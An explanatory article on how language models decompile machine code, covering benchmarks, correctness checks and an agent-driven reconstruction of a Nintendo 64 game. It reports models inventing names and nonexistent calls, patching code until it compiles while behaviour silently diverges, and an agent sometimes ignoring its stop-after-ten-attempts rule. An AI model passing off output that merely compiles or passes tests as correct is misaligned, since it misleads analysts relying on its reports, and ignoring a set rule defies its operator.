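# What success at binary decompilation shows about the general capability of language models

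## How compiled programs are turned back into source code

Decompilation produces source code, the text that programmers write and read, from a program that exists only as machine code. Language models have become good at it in about two years. Some people take this as a sign of a broad understanding of software, while others point out that, unlike in most work, the answer already exists and a machine can check much of it.

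A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, which lets it write both. Decompilers are much older than language models. Security analysts use decompilers to study malicious programs and to look for weaknesses in software whose makers don't publish the source code. Engineers use them to maintain old programs whose source code is lost.

### What a compiler discards

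A processor runs very simple instructions, such as copying a value into a register (one of a small number of storage slots inside the processor), adding two registers, or jumping elsewhere in the program if a value is zero. Few people write these instructions by hand. Most write in a language such as C and use a compiler to translate it. First, a preprocessor deletes the comments and pastes in shared definitions. The compiler proper then turns the text into assembly code, a readable notation with roughly one line per machine instruction. An assembler turns the assembly into bytes, and a linker joins the pieces into a runnable program, called the binary. Turning the bytes back into assembly is mostly routine, and the hard part is getting from there to C.

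*DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what compilation changes with a C function a few lines long. The function takes a number x, passes it to a second function and stores the result as y. If x is zero, it passes y to a third function and returns the result; otherwise it returns x + y. The names x and y do not appear in the assembly. The compiler moves x to another register so that it survives the first call, and y takes the register that became free. The test for whether x is zero becomes a jump that happens when x is not zero, and the call to the third function becomes a ordinary jump. Other instructions save and restore registers and match nothing in the source code. The assembly also lacks types. The conventions for passing arguments show which registers may hold them, but not whether a value is a number or a pointer (a memory address).

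The decompiler DeCompCert gives an idea of how much harder decompilation is when type information is missing. It handles only the output of one compiler, CompCert, and returns a result only when it can prove that the recovered program behaves like the assembly. It recovered all 3,173 test cases when it was given the exact signature of every function (the number and types of its arguments, and the type of its result). When it had to infer the signatures itself, it recovered 59%.

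Compilers also rewrite programs to make them faster. GCC, the compiler used in most decompilation studies, offers optimisation levels from O0 (none) to O3 (aggressive). At the higher levels, a compiler may copy the body of a short function into every place that calls it (inlining), repeat the body of a loop several times to save jumps, or delete code whose result is never used. A source function may then have no counterpart in the binary, or many. For *Decompile-Bench*, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,961 open-source projects at four optimisation levels and got about 100 million binary functions from roughly 5 million source functions. Many of the extra functions were duplicates or helper code from shared libraries.

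Many source programs can also compile to the same binary. In the strictest sense, decompiling a binary means choosing one of the source programs that a given compiler would turn into exactly that binary. There are infinitely many of these, because renaming a variable usually leaves the instructions unchanged. A "for" loop and the equivalent "while" loop often compile to the same instructions as well. Most decompilers are designed to produce a program that behaves like the original, even if it compiles to different bytes.

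A good enough analysis can in principle recover whatever is common to all the source programs that could have produced a binary, above all what the program computes. A decompiler can only guess at the details that differ between them, such as names, comments and much of the layout. Those guesses may be excellent, but the evidence for them has to come from outside the binary.

### What traditional decompilers do

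*The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces the field back to the 1960s and Maurice Halstead's work on a decompiler named D-Neliac. In the 1990s, Cifuentes and colleagues divided decompilation into stages, like a compiler run backwards, and most tools still work this way. The two best known are Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, and IDA Pro, a commercial product with a decompiler called Hex-Rays.

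A decompiler first disassembles the binary. No method does this perfectly for every program, because working out exactly which bytes of an arbitrary program can run as instructions is undecidable. The decompiler then translates the assembly into an intermediate notation, so that the later stages can work in much the same way for different processors. Next it builds a control-flow graph, which shows blocks of instructions that always run together and the jumps between them. Data-flow analysis follows each value from where the program computes it to where the program uses it, so that the decompiler can merge scattered uses of registers into variables. Type inference uses the way a program handles a variable to infer its type. For example, if the program reads memory at the address in a variable, that variable is probably a pointer. In the final stage, called structuring, the decompiler turns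 parts of the graph that match known patterns into "if" statements and loops, and uses "goto", a bare jump, for the rest. The output is pseudo-code that looks like C but often will not compile.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the logic of that output. Priya and colleagues point out that neither Ghidra nor IDA Pro guarantees that its output matches the binary, and researchers have found cases where it does not. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) are therefore too generous when they call the traditional tools mathematically sound in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey from October. The more common complaint is that the code these tools produce is tiring to read.

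### Language models arrive

In 2018 Katz and colleagues treated decompilation as translation from assembly into source code and trained a small neural network to do it. Tan, Luo and colleagues released a family of much larger open models in *LLM4Decompile* (2024). They measured re-executability, the share of programs whose decompiled code compiles and passes its tests. One of these models scored 45% on a C version of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming exercises, compared with 16% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o.

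General-purpose models have since caught up with the specialized ones. In *AutoDecompiler*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the assembly for a C version of HumanEval to GPT-5.6, a later OpenAI model with no special training for decompilation, and it scored 60%. IDA Pro scored 21% and Ghidra 14% on the same tests, though these two scores make the older tools look worse than they are. Only a quarter of IDA Pro's outputs compiled, and fewer of Ghidra's. In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) suspect that missing declarations cause much of this trouble, and they raised Ghidra's rates greatly just by exporting the types and functions that its output mentions.

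### One function in four versions

Shypula and colleagues also show the output of several decompilers for one short function. The original function finds the two factors of a whole number that are closest to each other, so 12 gives 4 and 3. It tries increasing values of x, divides the number by x to get y, and stops when x is at least as large as y and x times y equals the number. Then it stores both values.

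All the arithmetic is still visible in the assembly, which contains a division, a comparison, a multiplication, an instruction that adds one to a register, and a jump back to the start of the loop. At the end, two instructions write to memory, one at an address the caller supplied and the other four bytes after it. The assembly doesn't show whether these two locations are elements of an array or fields of a larger structure.

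| | Original | Ghidra | LLM4Decompile | Decaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | createDimensions | FUN_00101140 | SplitBij | get_shape |
| Arguments | arr, size | param_1, param_2 | r, n | self, area |
| Where the results go | an array | an array | an array | a structure with fields "cols" and "rows" |
| Loop | "while" with exits inside | "do ... while" with a "goto" | "for" | "while" |
| Result for 12 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
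| Result for 10 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |

Ghidra recovered the computation correctly but did not try to recover names, so the function's name is just a memory address with a prefix. The LLM4Decompile version is the easiest to read, but it is wrong because it leaves out the check that the two factors multiply back to the original number. For 10 it stops at 3 and 3, but a test that tried only 12 would not have caught the error.

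Decaf, the newer system of Shypula and colleagues, reproduced the function's behaviour correctly but invented names that have to do with images. It called the structure image_t and presented the function as working out an image's shape from its area, though nothing in the binary or the original source refers to images. The names are also inconsistent, since the code stores the variable "rows" in the field "cols" and the variable "cols" in the field "rows". The names don't affect how the program runs, because only the position of the fields in memory matters, but they could easily mislead someone reading the code.

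### Three ways of using a model

An end-to-end decompiler is a model that translates assembly directly into source code. Its training data is easy to produce, because anyone can compile open-source code and use the assembly as the input and the original source as the target output. The model isn't affected by a traditional decompiler's mistakes, but it has to do all of that tool's analysis itself.

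A refinement decompiler rewrites the pseudo-code produced by Ghidra or IDA Pro. The amount of rewriting varies a lot. In the main experiments of *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 gets a single request per function to replace generic names with descriptive ones, restore types where possible, and add comments. The prompt in *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* (2026) calls for more rewriting. The output must be C that compiles, reproduces the original behaviour exactly, and omits code that reflects the machine rather than the program, such as the checks that compilers insert to catch corrupted memory.

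Refinement can involve real reconstruction, as an example from *CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026) shows. The function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold, so it needs the absolute value of their difference. The compiler had implemented this by clearing the bit that holds a number's sign, which Ghidra showed literally as a bitwise AND with an unexplained data label. A baseline model copied the label into its own code, where it was undefined, and the result did not compile. Zhang and Li's system first generates a short description of the function's purpose, then uses it to write the code. Its version used C's standard absolute-value function, compiled, and passed the tests.

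That version also put the arguments in the original order (list, length, threshold), whereas Ghidra had put the threshold first. This kind of processor passes fractional numbers in different registers from addresses and whole numbers, so the binary doesn't show how the programmer ordered the two kinds relative to each other. The right order must have come from a habit common among C programmers or from exposure to the exercise, which is public.

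The remaining way of using a model is to let it try again. This needs a checker, which is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an output; for decompilers it is usually a compiler, a set of tests or a comparison of bytes. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) describes a typical loop:

1. Ghidra's output serves as the first draft, and a control program tries to compile it. If that fails, the compiler's error messages go to the model, which revises the code.
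2. Once the code compiles, the control program runs the tests. For any failure it sends back the input along with the expected and the actual output.
3. A further analysis looks for other inputs on which the draft and the original binary behave differently. It runs both programs to confirm each one before passing it on.
4. The loop ends when the control program accepts a draft or the time runs out.

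Liu and colleagues give a small example of this feedback. A function should fill a list with numbers that rise by two, so the input 3 should give 3, 5, 7. The model's first version compiled and was easy to read, but it produced 3, 7, 9. After seeing the failing case, the model corrected one expression, and the function produced the right list. Feedback loops like this can handle whole programs as well as single functions. *Recompilation Is Not Enough* (2026) applied one to 104 of the GNU Coreutils, the standard small command-line programs of Linux, and 91 of them compiled again and passed a set of output comparisons. The paper presents this as evidence of equivalence, not proof.

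Checkers can also help train the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Liu and colleagues trained their decompiler this way, allowing up to three attempts per function and basing the reward mainly on compilation and test results.

In most of these loops, a fixed script determines the next step. An agent is a language model that itself decides which tool to run, what to read and when to stop. Kohli and colleagues count only one published decompiler as fully an agent, Cao's system for software on small AVR microcontrollers. It reads the disassembly on its own initiative, recompiles its drafts, and compares their behaviour with the original's in a simulator. Agents can work for a long time without help, so researchers often describe them by their time horizon.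 This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

### Which approach leads

Kohli and colleagues sort 18 decompilers that use language models along five lines:

- whether the model is off the shelf, adapted to decompilation with extra training, or trained for it from an early stage;
- whether it answers in a single pass, works in a feedback loop or acts as an agent;
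- whether one model role does everything or several divide the work, for instance a writer and a reviewer;
- whether the input is assembly, pseudo-code or something richer;
- what extra help the model gets while working, such as retrieved examples, compiler errors or test results.

Twelve of the 18 work in a single pass, though some of these involve more steps than the term implies. Decaf generates many candidates, discards those that do not compile, and uses a second model to pick the one whose machine code looks most like the original's. Five use loops, and four of those five appeared as preprints in 2026, which the survey describes as a clear shift in the field.

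The survey also tested eight methods on the same 45,000 binaries. These came from 500 C functions, each compiled for nine processor types at five optimisation settings, with and without the names that some binaries retain. The readability column below shows how far each method scored above or below the traditional decompiler's pseudo-code on an index from 0 to 1.

| Method | Input | Control | Re-executability | Readability change |
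|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | pseudo-code | loop | 58% | +0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | pseudo-code | single pass | 35% | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | pseudo-code | single pass | 33% | +0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile (refinement) | pseudo-code | single pass | 26% | +0.10 |
| DeGPT | pseudo-code | single pass | 25% | +0.31 |
| SCCDEC | assembly | single pass | 7% | −0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile (end-to-end) | assembly | single pass | 5% | −0.47 |
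| Nova | assembly | single pass | 3% | −0.29 |

Agent4Decompile, which despite its name follows a script rather than acting as an agent, clearly does best at producing working code. Its loop probably explains much of the lead, because FidelityGPT and DeGPT used the same underlying model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, and did far worse. However, Cao's agent was not in the comparison because its code is not public, and neither was the system of Liu and colleagues. The 500 functions also come from a public collection older than all the models, so some models may have seen them in training. Kohli and colleagues accept this because they are comparing methods with one another, which seems fair for the ranking but less so for the percentages.

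Fixing compiler errors may explain the weak readability score. When Kohli and colleagues gave a single-pass system one round of compiler errors to fix, its gain in readability shrank by 18% because the model added defensive code to make the program compile.

Part of the large gap between pseudo-code and assembly in the table comes from averaging across processor types. The models that read assembly learned mostly from code for x86-64, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and they do very poorly on the others. On x86-64 alone, LLM4Decompile scores 22% from assembly and 32% from Ghidra's pseudo-code. Liu and colleagues, who trained matching models for the two kinds of input and tested them only on x86-64, report 73% from assembly and 79% from pseudo-code. On x86-64, then, the traditional decompiler adds roughly seven to ten percentage points.

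## What counts as a correct decompilation

A decompiled function that compiles and passes its tests may still be wrong, because a few tests can miss many errors. Researchers use several standards of correctness, and the choice of standard can change which tool ranks highest.

| Standard | What the output must do | Weaker standards it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | resemble the original source in wording or structure | none |
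| Recompilability | compile | none |
| Re-executability | compile and pass a fixed set of tests | recompilability |
| Behavioural agreement | act like the original on a wide range of generated inputs | recompilability, and re-executability if the generated inputs include the tests |
| Equivalence | act like the original on every input | all except text similarity |
| Byte identity | compile to exactly the bytes of the original binary | all except text similarity, for the same compiler and settings |

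### Code that looks right, and code that compiles

Decompiled code can resemble the original source without behaving correctly, and vice versa. *PCodeTrans* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that a single cast would have corrected. The program treats one byte as a signed number, but Hex-Rays declared it unsigned. The code then checks whether the byte is below zero, which an unsigned byte never is, so a whole block of the function could never run.

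DeCompCert's output is proved correct, yet it looks less like the source than Ghidra's does. On 100 functions from the compression library zlib, Priya and colleagues measured a median distance from the source text of 0.845 for DeCompCert and 0.691 for Ghidra, where lower is closer.

Recompilability is only slightly more informative, because code can compile without doing what the original program did. *DecompileBench* (Gao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) put decompiled functions back into 130 real programs and checked whether each program still took the same branches the same number of times. About 58% of the functions compiled, both in Hex-Rays' output and after GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, had refined that output. The programs ran as before with 42% of the Hex-Rays functions, but with only 25% of the refined ones. In one case the model replaced an incomplete function call with a call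 to a plausible-sounding function that did not exist. The compiler only issued a warning, and the code failed when it ran.

Repairing decompiled code until it compiles doesn't make it correct. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to 50 rounds to fix compiler errors in decompiled programs. The models could add stubs, which are minimal stand-ins for missing functions. Starting from IDA Pro's output, the model GLM-4.7 got 445 of 640 programs to build. Only 15 of those printed exactly what the original printed, and another 117 matched part of the original output. The test is strict because each program contains about 30 functions on average, but the drop is still very large.

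Recompilability also depends on what the evaluator supplies with the decompiled code. When Cui and colleagues tried to compile functions that Hex-Rays had decompiled from the GNU Coreutils, 0.5% compiled with nothing added. Without changing the function bodies, they raised this to 10% by adding type definitions, to 53% by also adding declarations of the called functions, and to 69% by also adding the global variables.

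### A wrong function that passed all ten tests

Passing tests is better evidence than compiling, because the code has to run and give the right answers. The tests may come from a benchmark or from the program's developers. Abusabha and Hwang mention one project that submitted its decompiled code to LeetCode, a website that grades programming exercises. All of these tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include.

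Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, examine decode6, a function from ExeBench, a large collection of C functions with tests. The function converts a position number v into coordinates x and y on a grid of a given width and height. The grid is divided into vertical bands six columns wide, except for the last band, which takes whatever columns are left. Positions fill one band at a time, row by row, starting from the highest y.

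A grid 16 wide and 8 high has two full bands of 48 positions each and a last band four columns wide, so position 100 falls in the last band. The original function returns (12, 6) for this position. SK2Decompile, which refines Hex-Rays' pseudo-code, produced a version that returns (8, −2), which is outside the grid.

| Step | Original | SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| Full bands before position 100 | 2 | 2 |
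| Width of the last band | 16 − 12 = 4 | 16 − 12 = 4 |
| Positions in the full bands | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Place within the last band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| x | 2 × 6 + 0 = 12 | 2 × 4 + 0 = 8 |
| y | 7 − 4 ÷ 4 = 6 | 7 − 36 ÷ 4 = −2 |

The original stores the standard band width, which is always 6, separately from the width of the current band. SK2Decompile's version stores both in one variable. Once the function reaches the last band, that variable changes to 4, and the code then treats the full bands as four columns wide too.

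The rewrite passed all ten tests that come with decode6. Every argument in those tests lies between 0 and 124, and none of the ten positions falls in the last band. SK2Decompile's version agreed with the original on 70 of 100 inputs that Liu, Raff and Micinski generated automatically, while the raw output of Ghidra and of Hex-Rays agreed on all 100.

LLM4Decompile's version also passed the ten tests, and it agreed with the original on 66 of the 100 generated inputs. To decide whether a position is in the last band, the original divides, whereas LLM4Decompile's version multiplies. The two checks are mathematically equivalent, but the product can exceed the largest number that fits in 64 bits and wrap around to a negative one. On a grid 10 billion wide and 1 billion high, position 0 then gets a y of about −2 × 10^18. Hardly anyone will need a grid that size, so this seems a much smaller fault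 than SK2Decompile's, which shows up on a small, ordinary grid, even though LLM4Decompile's version matched the original on fewer inputs.

### Searching for inputs that expose errors

Liu, Raff and Micinski call their method Decompile-Diverge. For each function, they generate a driver, a small program that turns raw bytes into arguments of the right types. They then run the original function under a fuzzer, which keeps altering inputs and saves those that reach new code. This produces a fixed set of inputs before they use any decompiled code.

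Each decompiled version runs on the same inputs as the original. The comparison covers the return value, the bytes the function wrote, the program's global variables, and any crash or endless loop. A function counts as matched if all of these agree on every input, and as divergent otherwise. For functions from real projects, a difference counts only if it recurs in four repeat runs.

The study covers 3,089 functions. Most come from four established benchmark collections, 291 come from open-source libraries on GitHub, and 287 contain publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Liu, Raff and Micinski tested eight systems that use language models, along with Ghidra and Hex-Rays on their own. They tested one of the eight both as a refiner and as an end-to-end decompiler.

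On the benchmarks that come with tests, 4.9% of the 12,133 outputs that passed every test diverged from the original function on the generated inputs. In about three quarters of those cases, the function gave a different result without crashing, which is the kind of error a user is least likely to notice. The highest rate was 13%, for the end-to-end decompiler Nova on HumanEval. The generated inputs also missed some errors. Of the 15,379 outputs that went through both checks, 1.2% failed a supplied test but matched the original on every input the fuzzer had found.

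About one in twenty passing outputs is wrong, which is too few to overturn the benchmark scores. The results on real library code are more worrying. In the table below, each figure is a percentage of all functions in its group, and each refinement decompiler is listed after the tool whose output it rewrites.

| Tool | Library functions: compile | Library functions: match | Vulnerable functions: compile | Vulnerable functions: match | Vulnerable functions: crash vanishes |
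|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75 | 74 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| LLM4Decompile | 90 | 62 | 64 | 38 | 9 |
| DeGPT, with a Qwen model | 74 | 69 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Hex-Rays | 81 | 78 | 23 | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 as refiner | 80 | 71 | 31 | 25 | 3 |
| SK2Decompile | 41 | 32 | 11 | 7 | 2 |

When LLM4Decompile refined Ghidra's output, the share of library functions that compile rose from 75% to 90%, but the share that match the original's behaviour fell from 74% to 62%. Refinement repaired 42 functions that had not matched in Ghidra's version, but 77 that had matched no longer did. None of the refinement decompilers matched more library functions than the tool it started from.

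LLM4Decompile matched 38% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 27% for Ghidra. Most of Ghidra's output did not compile because these functions depend heavily on types specific to their projects. Rewriting the pseudo-code can therefore yield more working code when most of it is unusable as it stands, even though rewriting introduces new errors.

### Vanished vulnerabilities and invented details

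Each vulnerable function comes with an input that makes the original crash. Of the 183 LLM4Decompile functions that compiled, 25 no longer crashed on that input. All 85 of Ghidra's compiled functions still crashed, but 11 of the 66 that GLM-5.2 decompiled directly from assembly did not.

A vulnerability may depend on the size of a type, the value of a constant or the absence of a check, and a model may change any of these while tidying the code. Suppose the original program stores a length in 16 bits, so that a large value wraps around to a small one. A version that stores the length in 32 bits will not have this bug. The change may help someone who wants a working replacement for an old program, but a security analyst who reads the rewritten code could wrongly conclude that the original is safe, because the code would show no sign of the bug.

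Liu, Raff and Micinski link many of the errors to how models handle details that a traditional decompiler could not recover. Hex-Rays, for example, may write `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, meaning the four bytes stored 40 bytes after the address in a1. This is ugly, but the reader can see that those bytes have not been identified. To turn the expression into ordinary C, a model has to supply a structure with a named field, and the binary contains no such name. All the refinement decompilers in the study except DeGPT removed 40% to 98% of these visible signs of missing information.

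Among the library functions that compiled, 53% of those with an invented field, type or function call diverged, compared with 20% of those without. The gap persists among functions of similar length, but it doesn't prove that the inventions cause the errors, because difficult functions may lead to more of both. "Invented" is a broad label. In a hand check of 60 flagged outputs, only 12% of the new names stood for things that did not exist. The rest renamed or replaced something real, most often with a standard library call in place of a project's own macro or wrapper.

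DeGPT edits the pseudo-code in place, and with the Qwen model it removed only 16% of the visible unknowns. Its output diverged on at most 5% of functions in every group. Divergence therefore seems to depend more on how much a tool rewrites the code than on whether it uses a language model.

### How far these results reach

All the matched rates are upper bounds, and the divergence rates are lower bounds, because a function may differ on inputs the fuzzer never tried or in ways the comparison does not record. For the library functions, the inputs reached 90% of the lines and 82% of the branches on average. Liu, Raff and Micinski also chose functions that a fuzzer can exercise, so the results may not hold for other kinds of code, such as code built around network connections.

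The choice of systems matters more for any claim about language models in general, because most of them are small models trained specially for decompilation. GLM-5.2 is the main exception. As a refiner, it scored 7 percentage points lower than Hex-Rays on matching behaviour, while LLM4Decompile scored 12 points lower than Ghidra. None of the systems searched for inputs on which its draft and the original binary behave differently.

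Some of the absolute figures also conflict with other studies. In this study, Ghidra passes the tests for 81% of the HumanEval functions and AutoDecompiler for 1%. The AutoDecompiler paper reports 14% for Ghidra and 73% for AutoDecompiler when it works from assembly. Gaps this large probably come more from how each study ran the tools and prepared their output for compilation than from the tools themselves. Comparisons within the study are safer because every tool went through the same procedure.

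### Running a recovered function inside the original program

Cui and colleagues show that a refinement decompiler with a better check can do far better than the tool it starts from. Their system, PCodeTrans, tests each recovered function inside the original program:

1. It compiles the function as a separate library, with types and declarations that stay consistent across the whole program.
2. It starts the original program and overwrites the beginning of the old function, in memory, with a jump to the new one.
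3. It connects the new function to the original's global variables and to the other functions it calls, so that everything else stays the same.
4. It runs the program's official test suite. If a test fails, it looks for memory errors, then steps through the old and new versions side by side to find where they part.

The last step gives the model much more information than a wrong final answer would. In one case, Hex-Rays had split a 28-byte stretch of memory into a 24-byte array and a separate 4-byte variable. Another function filled all 28 bytes at once, so in the recompiled code the separate variable never received its value. At the same line, the trace showed 16893 in the original and 0 in the recompiled version. The model used that evidence to rejoin the two pieces.

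Cui and colleagues tried the system on GNU Coreutils and GNU Binutils, a set of tools for working with binaries. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the model, 99.55% of the Coreutils functions and 99.89% of the Binutils functions compiled and passed, up from 66% and 79% for raw Hex-Rays. On stripped binaries, which lack names and type information, the rates were 97% and 98%. Single-pass refiners again did worse than raw Hex-Rays, with SK2Decompile reaching only 25% on Coreutils.

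These percentages are test results, so the objection from decode6 applies to them too. A function that the official tests never call cannot fail them, and some of the 99.55% may never have run. The rates also fall steeply for whole programs. PCodeTrans got every function right in 81% of the Coreutils programs, and in 26% of the stripped ones. Coreutils programs average 98 functions each. If errors were independent, a 99.55% success rate would leave 64% of programs free of errors, so the errors must cluster in fewer programs. Even in the 81%, each function passed on its own, with the rest of the original program in place. A program rebuilt entirely from source would also need the original's data laid out correctly, which PCodeTrans doesn't attempt.

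### Solving for a difference

A fuzzer finds differences by trial and error, and can easily miss one that only a few inputs trigger. *Revisiting Re-executability* gives the example of a function that should reject any request to read past the end of a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory. The decompiled version adds the starting position to the requested length and checks that the total does not exceed the buffer's size. It passed all the supplied tests, including those at the boundary. But a 32-bit number wraps around to zero after 4,294,967,295. If a request asks for one byte at position 4,294,967,295, the total is zero and the decompiled version accepts the request, which is a vulnerability the original did not have.

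The system in *Revisiting Re-executability* uses symbolic execution to look for inputs on which the original binary and the recompiled draft give different results. Symbolic execution treats each input as an unknown, as in algebra. For every path through each program, it records the conditions an input must meet to follow that path and a formula for the result. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies the conditions of one path in each program and makes the two formulas give different results. If it finds one and running both programs confirms the difference, the model gets the case as feedback.

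The evaluation covered 120 functions, two processor types and four optimisation levels, for a total of 960 tasks. The method found confirmed differences in 4.5% of the first drafts to pass all ten supplied tests, and a fuzzer found them in 2.4%. The 4.5% is close to the 4.9% from Decompile-Diverge, although the systems and search methods were different.

After the full repair process, 97.2% of the tasks had a draft that passed the tests. In 56.5% of the tasks, the draft passed and the symbolic comparison also finished without finding a difference. Only about 1% ended with a known difference. In most of the other tasks with passing drafts, the comparison ran out of time or was incomplete for some other reason, so whether those drafts are correct is unknown. Even a finished comparison covers only memory buffers of limited size, and the method needs extra support for functions that depend on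 files or global variables.

Symbolic feedback also helped in a separate experiment, where the model had one attempt to fix each draft that compiled but failed a test. With test results alone, 90.1% of the revised drafts passed, compared with 93.3% with symbolic feedback. That gain is modest, since results varied by about two points between repetitions. The gain was clearer in a follow-up check, in which a DeepSeek model compared each revised draft with the original source code and proposed inputs that might still expose an error. When the researchers ran these inputs, they confirmed differences from the original in 11.3% of the drafts repaired from test results and 6.3% of those repaired with symbolic feedback.

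The behavior a checker compares can matter as much as the inputs it tries. The system in *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* needs no supplied tests, because it fuzzes each draft against the original binary. When its fuzzer compared little more than return values, 17.6% of the drafts it accepted failed a separate test suite. The share fell to 9.4% when the fuzzer used better starting inputs and compared memory contents, printed output, exit codes and crashes as well.

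### Proof and exact bytes

Only a proof, or an exhaustive test of a small enough set of inputs, can establish equivalence on every input. DeCompCert gets its proofs by checking its work at each of several stages. At each stage, unproved software proposes a slightly more C-like version of the program, and a checker that has been proved correct accepts or rejects it. At some stages, the checker runs the compiler on the proposal and requires exactly the code that the stage started from. A bad proposal can therefore make DeCompCert fail, but cannot make it return a wrong program. The proofs rely on CompCert, a compiler with a complete mathematical description, which GCC lacks.

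Byte identity is much easier to check. If a recovered program compiles to the original bytes, it behaves like the original on every input. Fans who rebuild the source code of old video games often work to this standard. But it rejects many correct answers, because the same source usually compiles to different bytes at a different optimisation level, and writing a loop in another way may also change the bytes.

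Decompiled C code can compile to the same bytes as the original program and still differ from it in meaning. Priya and colleagues give the example of dividing x by y on an ARM processor. If y is zero, the processor's division instruction returns zero, but the C language leaves division by zero undefined, so a compiler may do anything. One compiler can turn the C expression x / y into exactly the original instruction, and another could turn it into code that behaves differently when y is zero.

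DeCompCert was run without the original signatures on 30 small programs, and 23 of the results behaved like the original when compiled and run. An interpreter that follows CompCert's formal rules for C got stuck or reported undefined behaviour on 15 of those 23. The proof allows for this because it guarantees that the assembly reproduces only what the C code is defined to do. It guarantees full equivalence only if the C code never does anything undefined.

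### What no checker judges

A program with absurd names can pass every check above. Tests can reveal some type errors, such as treating a signed number as unsigned, because that can change the result of a comparison. But they often can't detect whether the original used an array or a structure. DeCompCert produced proved C code for 15 source files from zlib, but only three had the original argument and result types for every function.

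The more readable of two decompilations can also be the incorrect one. Liu, Huang and colleagues compare two decompilations of a function that checks five numbers in turn and reports the first one that is not above zero. The decompiler angr produced a tidy chain of conditions but declared all five numbers unsigned, so −1 counts as more than four billion and passes the check. Ghidra's version is correct, though its line `return (0 < e) + 4` takes a moment to decipher.

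The simplest measures of readability count lines, variables and "goto" statements, so they cannot detect a misleading name. Studies with human readers can, but they are expensive, so researchers now often use language models to score the code instead. Liu, Huang and colleagues used three models to score traditional decompilers on 18 criteria, grouped under names, structure, types, meaning and context. IDA Pro came first overall. Every tool did worst on meaning, which includes helpful comments and recognising a familiar algorithm, with averages between 2.5 and 4 out of 10. The three models' rankings largely matched, but this doesn't show that human analysts would rank the tools the same way.

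Gao and colleagues used a Qwen model to compare pairs of outputs on 12 criteria. On a sample of 30, its verdicts agreed well with those of two experts. The Qwen model rated MLM, which was built for decompilation, highest overall, with a score of 1581 to Hex-Rays' 1162 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. But when the functions ran inside real programs, MLM's preserved the program's behaviour 20% of the time, compared with 42% for Hex-Rays'.

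One of the 12 criteria was whether the code recovered the function's core behaviour. The ranking on each criterion was close to the overall ranking, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that the measure is reliable. The similarity could also mean that clean-looking code led the judge to score it higher on every criterion, including correctness. The judge also had the original source code for comparison, which an analyst working from a binary usually lacks.

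## Language models and the source code of old video games

Publishers have lost the source code of many old video games and keep most of the rest private, so fans often reconstruct it. Many try to write code that the original compiler will turn into exactly the same bytes as the original game, which they call matching decompilation. This leaves the programmer fewer choices than most programming does, and comparing the bytes shows whether an attempt worked. If language models do well mainly on constrained tasks that a machine can check, they should do especially well at matching decompilation.

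One well-documented example is Snowboard Kids 2, a 1999 racing game for the Nintendo 64. Chris Lewis started decompiling it in September 2024 and has described on his blog how he came to use language models for more of the work.

### From assistant to unattended loop

*Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* (Lewis, 2025) illustrates matching with a small function. Its eleven instructions read a number from memory, set it to 4 if it is lower, and pass it to another function. The assembly contains one call, but Lewis's C code contains two, one in each branch of an "if" statement. A version with a single call would behave the same way but might compile to different instructions. The match doesn't show why the number has to be at least 4.

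At this stage Lewis chose each function himself and brought in an agent only when he got stuck. The agent, usually Claude, worked in a folder with tools that compiled its draft and reported how much of the machine code matched. It would try dozens of variations, and it could pick out an audio routine in assembly that looked like noise to Lewis. But it made mistakes in simple arithmetic, such as working out the position of a field in a structure, and it struggled to reproduce the control flow of complex functions. Lewis thought relying solely on an agent "won't get you far".

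By December 2025 he was leaving Claude to work alone for eight hours or more. Lewis's second post, *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, describes the loop:

1. A scoring program ranks the unmatched functions by estimated difficulty and picks the easiest.
2. A script starts Claude, which sets up a matching environment for that function, a separate folder with the assembly and the tools it needs.
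3. Claude writes C code, compiles it, compares the result with the original bytes and revises the code.
4. If about ten attempts bring no progress, Claude should give up and add the function to a list of difficult ones.
5. If the bytes match, Claude adds the code to the project, checks that the whole game still builds correctly, and commits the change, which saves it in the project's history.
6. The script starts Claude again with the next function.

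The first version of the scoring program used a formula Lewis made up. It added the number of instructions, the size of the function's temporary storage, and extra points for branches and jumps. After a few hundred successes and failures, he fitted the weights statistically. The size of the temporary storage predicted almost nothing, so he dropped it. The stopping rule worked less well, because Claude sometimes did not follow it and made dozens of attempts.

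Willison (2025) gives dated figures from the project's progress chart, and the rest come from Lewis's later posts.

| Period | Way of working | Code matched by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September to 17 November 2025 | Lewis leads and agents assist | 25%, up from 20% |
| to 2 December 2025 | unattended loop, easiest functions first | 45% |
| after 2 December | the same loop, until progress slowed | 58% |
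| to early January 2026 | functions similar to solved ones first | about 75% |
| to May 2026 | newer models, with expert help on the last functions | 100% |

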